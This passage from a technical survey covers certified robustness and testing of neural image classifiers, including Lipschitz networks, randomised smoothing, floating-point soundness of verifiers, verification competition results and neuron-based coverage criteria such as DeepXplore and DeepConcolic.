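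Such a certificate takes so little computation that a deployed system could produce one with every prediction. As Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate does not use the correct label, so it shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Until recently, Lipschitz networks did badly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Attention has no simple Lipschitz limit, so the design moves information across the image by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down, which leaves lengths unchanged. On ImageNet, one network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A second network, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for the best earlier Lipschitz network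 in the paper's comparison.

These radii are not comparable with ℓ∞ radii. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over all the colour values of an ImageNet image, changes each by less than a tenth of the smallest step in a digital image. The same radius also allows a single value to change by 36 steps.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* tests how well a network certified for Euclidean distance withstands ℓ∞ attacks. The CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy was 68.8% at ε = 2/255, slightly higher than that of networks trained for that radius. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, compared with about 35% for interval-trained networks.

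Lipschitz networks can also directly limit the effect of ℓ∞ changes. In SortNet, each neuron shifts its inputs by learned constants, sorts their absolute values, and takes a weighted sum, where the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, neither do the sorted values or their weighted sum. This holds at every layer, so each class score changes by at most ε. An image is therefore certified if its top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

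### Certified accuracy and the accuracy given up

The table lists the highest certified accuracies for ℓ∞ perturbations in the papers discussed here. Where SortNet has the highest accuracy, the table also lists the best result for an ordinary ReLU network.

| Images and ε | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Distillation with interval loss | 79.2% | 65.1% |
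| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distillation with interval loss (best ReLU network) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned afresh | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Distillation with mixed loss | 28.6% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary accuracy of certified networks is about 16 points below the 95% of a good ordinary classifier at ε = 2/255, and about 40 points below it at ε = 8/255. The gap is partly due to the small seven-layer convolutional network used in most of these experiments. Comparing the certified students of Melis and colleagues with their adversarially trained teachers removes this difference, because both have the same architecture. The students were less accurate than the teachers by 9.5 points at ε = 2/255, 19.9 points at ε = 8/255 and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet.

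At ε = 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has hardly improved since the original interval method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned that method and reached 35.4%, less than half a percentage point below the best recent result. De Palma suspects, given SortNet's lead, that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

The published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune training settings on the test images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did this for their main results, including the TinyImageNet figure in the table, to allow comparison with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments at both radii, tuning on images held out from the training set. Every resulting trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, and nearly every one at 8/255, was worse than at least one they had found by tuning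 on the test set.

### Variation between training seeds

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order in which it sees the training images. Le and Cao trained their ten MNIST networks identically except for the seed, and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54 of the 100 images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

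Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. They also reviewed eleven papers on certified robustness whose largest reported gains ranged from about 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

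This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The ten MNIST networks had no certified training, and the largest variation occurred at a radius where the average number of certified images was falling steeply, from 82 at ε = 0.006 to 22 at ε = 0.008, or about 30 images per 0.001. A seed that shifted the certifiable radii by just 0.001 would therefore change the score by about one standard deviation.

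Certified training appears to be much more consistent. The six runs behind De Palma's 64.4% average had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.24 points, which implies a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. With that much variation, a one-point gain can be real, but a gain of a few tenths from a single run is weak evidence, so the call for confidence intervals is still justified.

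A certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so a company that retrains its classifier has to verify it again, even if the data and settings are the same. The company can't safely assume that a training seed that scores well on some images will score well on others. When Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

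### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far either train a network specially or restrict its layers. **Randomised smoothing** instead treats the network as a black box and certifies a new classifier built around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. It runs the original network, called the base classifier, on each copy and returns the most frequent label. This vote is an estimate. In the exact definition, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to return under this noise.

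Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p at some image, and p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label at every image within a Euclidean distance below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of normally distributed values lie below the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations.

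The formula comes from a worst-case argument:

1. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. A share p of the cloud falls in the region where the base classifier returns the winning label.
2. Moving the image moves the whole cloud by the same amount, so some of it may leave the region.
3. Of all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement and lies behind it.
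4. That boundary is at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The label's share therefore cannot drop to one half until the image has moved at least that far.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the base classifier works, so it can be a network of any size or type.

### Sampling and the chance of error

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate label, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the formula. The chance that the bound is too high is at most 0.1%.

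Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label. The lower bound on p is then about 0.99, and the certified radius is

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

A large radius needs many samples even when every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1%, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
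|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. At 1,000 copies per second, the last row takes 100 seconds for one image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network.

A Euclidean radius of 1.16 lets any single colour value change across its full range, from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it allows a change of only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, per value, which is less than a single step of 1/255. Covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 would require a Euclidean radius of about 3. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would then have to fail on fewer than about one noisy copy in a billion, and confirming this would take billions of samples.

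### What kind of guarantee smoothing gives

A verifier proves a property of the network it examines, whereas smoothing certifies the majority vote of a base classifier over noisy copies of an image. A system that runs the base classifier once on each image therefore gets no guarantee. The base classifier may have counterexamples very close to an image with a large certified radius.

The guarantee is also statistical. With an error probability of 0.1% per image, a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. More samples can reduce this probability but never bring it to zero. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise. When the system receives an altered image inside the certified ball, it must sample again, and a finite vote could abstain or, rarely, return another label.

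These limitations may be acceptable in exchange for certificates on large networks. Hu and colleagues, who prefer the deterministic approach, say that the rate of false certificates is below 0.1% and that each image requires thousands of network runs. For many users, the computation will matter more than the small chance of error. Brau and colleagues see both the computation and the chance of error as serious obstacles to using the method.

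### The current state of smoothing

Accuracy depends on how well the base classifier handles noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes a colour value by half of the full scale, which makes many photographs hard to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

A later approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together form the base classifier, so the proof is unchanged. The best denoisers have been diffusion models, which are already trained to remove noise because that is how they generate images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius, without training either one further.

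Diffusion models can misjudge how much noise an image contains, so the denoised images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to withstand this difference, and reports the highest certified accuracies at the time for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Choosing σ separately for each image is difficult because the proof assumes the same σ throughout the ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* is one attempt to go beyond a single noise level for all images, and it also relies on a diffusion denoiser.

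On ImageNet, smoothing still achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks. It reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 in 2022, while the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network reached 41.2% at a radius of only 0.14.

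## Whether a proof about the network holds for the program that runs

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers. A deployed classifier is a program that stores each number with limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation. The verifier is also a program, and it rounds too. A user who reads "holds" may therefore be relying on three separate claims:

- The network is robust when every operation is exact.
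- The verifier's arithmetic and code are correct, so its answer about the exact network is right.
- The program that classifies images in use is robust, with its own rounding and order of operations.

A network can be robust in exact arithmetic but not when it runs as a program. The smallest margin of the two-neuron network is k − 2, so the network is barely robust when k = 2.00000001. Single precision, a 32-bit number format common in neural networks, has no number between 2 and about 2.00000024, so a program that uses it stores k as exactly 2. For the input (1, 0), the program computes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is a tie and therefore a counterexample. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, the network is still robust.

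### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so it cannot represent every whole number above 2^53. The next number it can store is 2^53 + 2, and the usual rounding rule turns 2^53 + 1 into 2^53. A program that works from left to right therefore gets

- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

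although the exact answer is 1 in both cases. Single precision reaches the same limit at 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but the order of addition can change the result for small ones too. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the program adds from left to right, and 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first.

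A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the programmer rarely chooses the order. Parallel processors split a long sum into pieces and combine the results. Szász and colleagues note that the order can depend on the hardware, the memory size, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On some systems the order changes from one run to the next.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

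Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. This depends on the environment, which includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software and every order of operations that may occur. Local robustness in an environment then means:

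for every x′ in the perturbation set that the format can represent, and every margin m that the program may compute for x′, m > 0

A verifier that uses floating-point numbers can still be theoretically sound if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, because the interval then always contains the exact value. For example, when it evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, it bounds the first sum between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and so the result between 0 and 2. This interval contains both the exact value, 1, and the 0 that a program may compute.

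For 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, every step is exact, so the verifier's interval contains only 1. This is the exact sum, but a program that adds the same three numbers in a different order can return 0. In an environment that allows both orders, the verifier is theoretically sound but not practically sound.

Szász and colleagues prove several general results about interval arithmetic applied to sums:

- The interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses.
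- If the verifier adds in the order that gives the program its lowest possible result, its lower bound is valid for every result the program can produce. The same is true of the upper bound and the highest result.
- If the environment allows every order, then under any fixed rounding rule there are numbers and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible result.
- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, whether the verifier sorts them by value or by absolute value.

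These results concern sums of constants, but a network's layers consist largely of sums. Tighter relaxations don't avoid the problem, because CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes reduce to much the same interval calculation when the inputs are constants.

Trying every order is infeasible, since there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. A closely related problem is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is too. It is easier to fix the environment so that the program always uses one known order. Bound propagation that follows the same order, with the same precision and rounding, is then practically sound. But the proof applies only to that environment, and a new processor, library or batch size may invalidate it.

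A designer can build a network that behaves differently when deployed than it did when verified. Szász and colleagues used such MNIST networks to test eight verifiers on 100 images, and none was practically sound. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed on three of the four networks they were tested on, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono failed on two. All eight missed a difference in behaviour between single and double precision, and all eight failed on a network whose bad behaviour never appeared in the eight environments tried. The second failure shows a gap in the guarantee, but users of those environments would not have encountered it.

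Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used rounding to show that two verifiers were unsound. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the optimiser that a verifier relied on. A verifier that computes exactly would avoid errors of its own, but it would still be checking the network in exact arithmetic instead of the deployed one.

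### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigated how often rounding matters in networks that were trained normally rather than built to mislead a verifier. It used three single-precision networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The certifier used a Lipschitz constant and computed in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

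Such certificates do exist, but at Euclidean radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among ordinary digital images found no counterexample to any certificate for a test image. Most test images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

Lower precision makes the problem larger. In 16-bit half precision, Murray found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. The largest radius is more than twice the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary digital image.

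Murray also altered the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger. Their test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the exact certifier still certified most of the MNIST images. At the usual radii, the search now refuted the certificates of 24 test images for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. Other certificates may also be false, because the search was incomplete.

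Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for someone who trains a network normally and runs it in single precision. It is more serious for someone who gets the network from an untrusted supplier, because a certificate for the exact network cannot rule out this kind of tampering.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Ordinary programming mistakes can also make a verifier wrong. They are hard to detect on difficult instances, because when one verifier returns "holds" and nobody can find a counterexample, the answer may be correct or the result of a bug. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found these answers unsound.

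*SoundnessBench* solves this problem by planting counterexamples in advance. It chooses a point near the edge of an image's perturbation set, then trains a network to misclassify that point by a small margin while correctly classifying the altered images that an attack finds elsewhere in the set. These aims conflict, so the training reuses attacks from up to 300 earlier passes through the data to prevent old weaknesses from returning. *SoundnessBench* then runs much stronger attacks on each set and discards the planted counterexample if any of them succeed.

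The result is 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The original benchmark mixes these with instances that have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property fails. The version in the 2025 competition contains only instances with counterexamples, so a verifier that reports "holds" on any of them likely has a bug.

The tests exposed errors in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, returned "holds" for all ten planted instances on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. Both verifiers use a library that computed wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a distance other than its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave wrong answers on networks with smooth activations and on vision transformers. Its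 developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown.

Comparing verifiers with each other can also miss bugs in the shared library, because two tools that run the same faulty code can agree on a wrong answer.

A clean result on *SoundnessBench* is weaker evidence than a failure. *SoundnessBench* found no errors in PyRAT, for example, but an instance on which a verifier runs out of time cannot reveal a wrong "holds". The benchmark's networks are also small and use only a few kinds of layer, so it can miss bugs in other operations.

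### Wrong answers in the competition

The verification competition counts a tool's answer as incorrect if the tool returns "holds" and another tool finds a valid counterexample, or if it returns "violated" without a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues published two counts for the regular track in 2025. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

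| Verifier | Incorrect with no tolerance | Incorrect with a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either rule. SobolBox has so many because it is not designed to be sound. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and returns "holds" if the extremes it finds satisfy the property.

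The organisers considered a tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. Suppose an image has an exact margin very close to zero. A verifier running on a GPU may compute a margin of −0.0000001 and report a counterexample. The organisers' machine may add the same products in a different order and get +0.0000001, so the label is correct on that machine.

For every tool in the table, the tolerance added exactly as many errors as it removed correct "holds" answers, so every added error was a "holds" answer that a borderline counterexample contradicted. Many of these answers may still be right about the exact network. For example, if the smallest margin is 0.0000005, the property holds, but a tolerance of 0.000001 makes it count as violated. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both be considered correct.

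In 2026 the organisers changed the rule, and a counterexample must now lie exactly within the perturbation set. If it also violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment, it counts against tools that returned "holds". If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the other tools lose none. This makes the scoring reproducible, but the label of a borderline image can still differ on other machines.

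NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results in 2026 and nnenum had 58. The newcomer Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts therefore mix false proofs with badly reported counterexamples.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray extends Lipschitz certificates to the program that actually runs. The program itself has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network's margin and subtracts two bounds on the rounding error. An image x is certified at radius ε if

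computed margin at x − L·ε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0

Here E(x) bounds the error in the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every changed image in the ball. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at the changed image, then to the computed margin there, and each of the three subtracted terms covers one of these steps.

The rounding bounds come from a standard result about sums of products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 products, this factor is about 0.005% in single precision, where u is 2^−24, and 47% in half precision, where u is 2^−11. The bound holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to find the worst order.

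The extra terms reduce certified accuracy. Some of the loss can be recovered by running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring how far the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones.

| Images | Euclidean radius | Exact network | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
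| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The rounding bound grows with the length of the image vector, which is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for a collection of handwritten characters. The size of the network does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10, because a network with the same hidden layers lost less than one point on the characters.

The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. A GPU version of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding lost much more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, dropping from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison undercounted its rounding errors.

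Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks and Euclidean perturbations, and it certifies nothing in half precision. Hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules may invalidate the certificate.

### Other ways to cover the deployed program

A mixed-integer encoding can include rounding as well as the state of each ReLU. According to Murray, the verifier FMIPVerify does this by enclosing the floating-point results in intervals of real numbers. Its published tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

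Another approach translates the network into ordinary program code and checks it with a general software verifier, which already models floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC settled 162 tasks with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist. So analysing the code does not guarantee a correct answer, and these tools leave most tasks unsettled.

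Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as hundredths, so 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 becomes 10 + 20 + 30. Sums are therefore exact in any order, as long as no result exceeds the largest storable number. Products still need rounding, but the error of each is at most a fixed fraction of a unit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practically sound verification. The user has to convert the network to fixed point and verify the converted version, which may be less accurate than the original.

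### Checking the verifier's work

A machine-checked certifier, such as the exact one by Tobler and colleagues in Murray's experiments, comes with a computer-checked proof that it is correct. The proof removes most doubts about the certifier's code and arithmetic, but it still concerns the exact network, which is why Murray could find false certificates for the running program. The certifier also requires much more computation. For the CIFAR-10 network, computing the Lipschitz constants in exact fractions takes tens of hours, compared with about 20 seconds for Murray's method.

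The theory behind Murray's new method was checked in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler's certifier has verified code but ignores rounding in the network, which Murray's accounts for.

Developers can make a verifier output a proof with every "holds" and check that proof with a much simpler program, instead of proving the whole verifier correct. For branch and bound, the proof can list the cases and give a contradiction for each. In the two-neuron network with k = 2.5, for example, one case is contradictory because 2·x1 cannot reach 2.5. The checker confirms each contradiction using exact fractions and checks that the cases cover the whole perturbation set. Its result doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or tuned its bounds.

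A long search can produce a very large proof, because every settled case needs its own contradiction. The proof also covers only the checker's description of the network. If that description uses real numbers, the guarantee does not cover rounding in the deployed program. *SoundnessBench* notes that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for "holds" results as a longer-term goal of the competition, as the organisers had the year before.

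## Coverage criteria based on neurons

A test runs the deployed program, so its result includes every effect of rounding. Testing also works on networks far too large to verify. But each test checks only one image, so a developer needs a way to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. The earliest coverage criteria for neural networks measure thoroughness using the recorded outputs of individual neurons.

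### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image. **Neuron coverage** is the share of covered neurons:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test x) / (number of neurons)

The formula printed in their paper has "for all" tests, but the text and the experiments use "at least one".

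With t = 0, a ReLU neuron is covered if at least one image gives it a positive output. In an experiment with t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs separately for each image, so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Ten random test images covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in three MNIST networks, but at most 1.5% in three ImageNet networks. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7% to 83.6%.

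The criterion is based on the idea that each neuron tends to respond to a particular feature, so a neuron that no test activates may represent a learned feature that has not been tested. An experiment on an MNIST network with 268 neurons gives this some support. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 46, so a more varied test suite tends to cover more neurons.

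However, neuron coverage does not measure which neurons are activated together. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of low coverage with a network that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and might mistake a clown for a car. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons, so a test suite could reach full coverage without including a clown.

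### Ranges, extremes and the most active neurons

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, object to using a single threshold for all neurons, because a value that is extreme for one neuron may be ordinary for another. They also object to the rescaling, because it can give the same output different values on different images. For example, if three neurons output 1, 2 and 11 on one image and 1, 2 and 3 on another, the second neuron's rescaled value is 0.1 on the first image and 0.5 on the second, although it outputs 2 on both.

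Their own criteria start from the training images. They run the network on all of them and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. Four criteria then measure how the test images compare:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. The score is the share of all these sections that at least one test reaches.
- **Boundary coverage** gives each neuron two further regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. The score is the share of these regions that the tests reach.
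- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the upper regions.
- **Top-k coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Suppose the outputs of both neurons in the two-neuron network ranged from 0 to 1 on the training inputs, and we divide each range into five sections. The test (0.5, 0) gives both neurons an output of 0.5, so it reaches 2 of the 10 sections, or 20%. The test (1, 0.5) gives outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. Only the first is above the training range, so strong activation coverage is 1 out of 2 and boundary coverage is 1 out of 4. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network because the output of a ReLU is never below zero.

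Ma and colleagues measured coverage on three small MNIST networks and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They then added one attacked image for every test image and measured again. The table shows the results for two of the networks under an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 (MNIST), test images | With attacked images | ResNet-50 (ImageNet), test images | With attacked images |
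|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 71.5% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Boundary | 8.6% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong activation | 14.9% | 20.2% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 | 49.3% | 53.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |

Neuron coverage hardly changed when they added the same images, and they take this as a sign that it cannot distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. The comparison is flawed because adding images to a test suite can never lower its coverage, and the attacked images doubled the size of the suite. Adding the same number of new, unaltered images might have raised the scores too.

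In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by keeping the suite at 1,000 MNIST images and replacing up to a tenth of them with attacked versions. Boundary and strong activation coverage still rose, while neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 did not. The first two criteria therefore respond to unusual images, at least when the attack can change every pixel by 0.3, as in this experiment.

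### From conditions and decisions to pairs of neurons

All these criteria treat neurons separately, except that top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to test how one layer affects the next. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists DO-178C for avionics and ISO 26262 for automobiles among the standards that mandate such techniques.

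These are the four tests that satisfy MC/DC for the earlier example, "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4":

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Each condition changes the decision by itself in one pair of tests: "a > 3" in tests 2 and 3, "b = 0" in tests 3 and 4, and "c ≠ 4" in tests 1 and 4.

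In the neural version, a neuron is a decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Two tests together cover a pair made up of one condition neuron and one decision neuron. A neuron "switches" if it is on for one test and off for the other. There are four criteria, because each neuron in the pair can either switch or merely change its value:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
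|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | none switches | switches |
| Value-sign | changes value, does not switch | none switches | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | none switches | changes value, does not switch |
| Value-value | changes value, does not switch | none switches | changes value, does not switch |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun, Huang and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no minimum for the condition neuron.

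Their worked example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. The first layer is

- a1 = ReLU(4·x1 + x2)
- a2 = ReLU(−2·x2)
- a3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

and the first neuron of the second layer is b1 = ReLU(2·a1 − 7·a2 + a3). The table gives the value that enters each ReLU for two tests.

| Test | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

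The paper counts a neuron as on if this value is exactly 0. Between the two tests, a1 and b1 switch off, while a2 stays on and a3 stays off. The tests therefore give sign-sign coverage of the pair (a1, b1).

But b1 switched off because a2 rose from 0 to 2, which contributed −14 to b1's input. If only a1 had changed, that input would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition by keeping the others the same. Sign-sign coverage only requires the other neurons to stay on if they were on and off if they were off, and their values can otherwise change by any amount. It therefore doesn't establish that one neuron independently affects another, and showing this kind of independent effect was the purpose of MC/DC.

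Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. A neuron that switches sign between two tests must be on in one of them, so full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. Sign-sign coverage also requires many more tests, since two adjacent layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 pairs.

### Generating tests with several networks

A coverage criterion can also guide the search for new tests. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, changes images to try to activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If a changed image still has a clear correct label, a disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand.

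The search works as follows:

1. Take an image to which all the networks give the same label c.
2. Pick one network at random, and pick a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Change the image by gradient ascent to increase the objective

   (sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ1·(the chosen network's probability for c) + λ2·(the output of the inactive neuron)

4. When the networks disagree, add the image to the test suite and start again from another image.

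The numbers λ1 and λ2 set the relative weight of the three terms. The tool also restricts the changes to ones that imitate real conditions. It can lighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover part of the image with a rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, nine of which processed images. Starting from 2,000 images for each network, they found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for the three ImageNet networks and between 827 and 1,968 for the three MNIST networks. One driving network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The method cannot find mistakes that all the networks make.

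These results do not show how much the coverage term contributed, because the search also maximises disagreement directly. In a separate experiment on MNIST, adding the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over three runs and reduced the average number of disagreements from 798 to 705. The changed images were on average 19% further from their originals, measured by the sum of the pixel changes. Pei and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity. But a set of images that all became much brighter would score highly on this measure, so the greater distance is weak evidence that the tests found different kinds of failure.

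### Concolic testing

Ordinary concolic testing combines concrete runs of a program with symbolic analysis, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that leads down a new path. Sun, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, where fixing the activation pattern turns the problem into a linear program. Their tool, DeepConcolic, needs only one network and one starting image:

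1. Run the network on the tests collected so far. Find an item that no test covers and the test that comes closest to covering it. For neuron coverage, this is the inactive neuron whose input is nearest to zero, after an adjustment for the typical size of values in its layer.
2. Keep the state that this test gives to every neuron in the earlier layers, but require the chosen neuron to be on.
3. Solve a linear program for the image that satisfies these constraints with the smallest change to any pixel.
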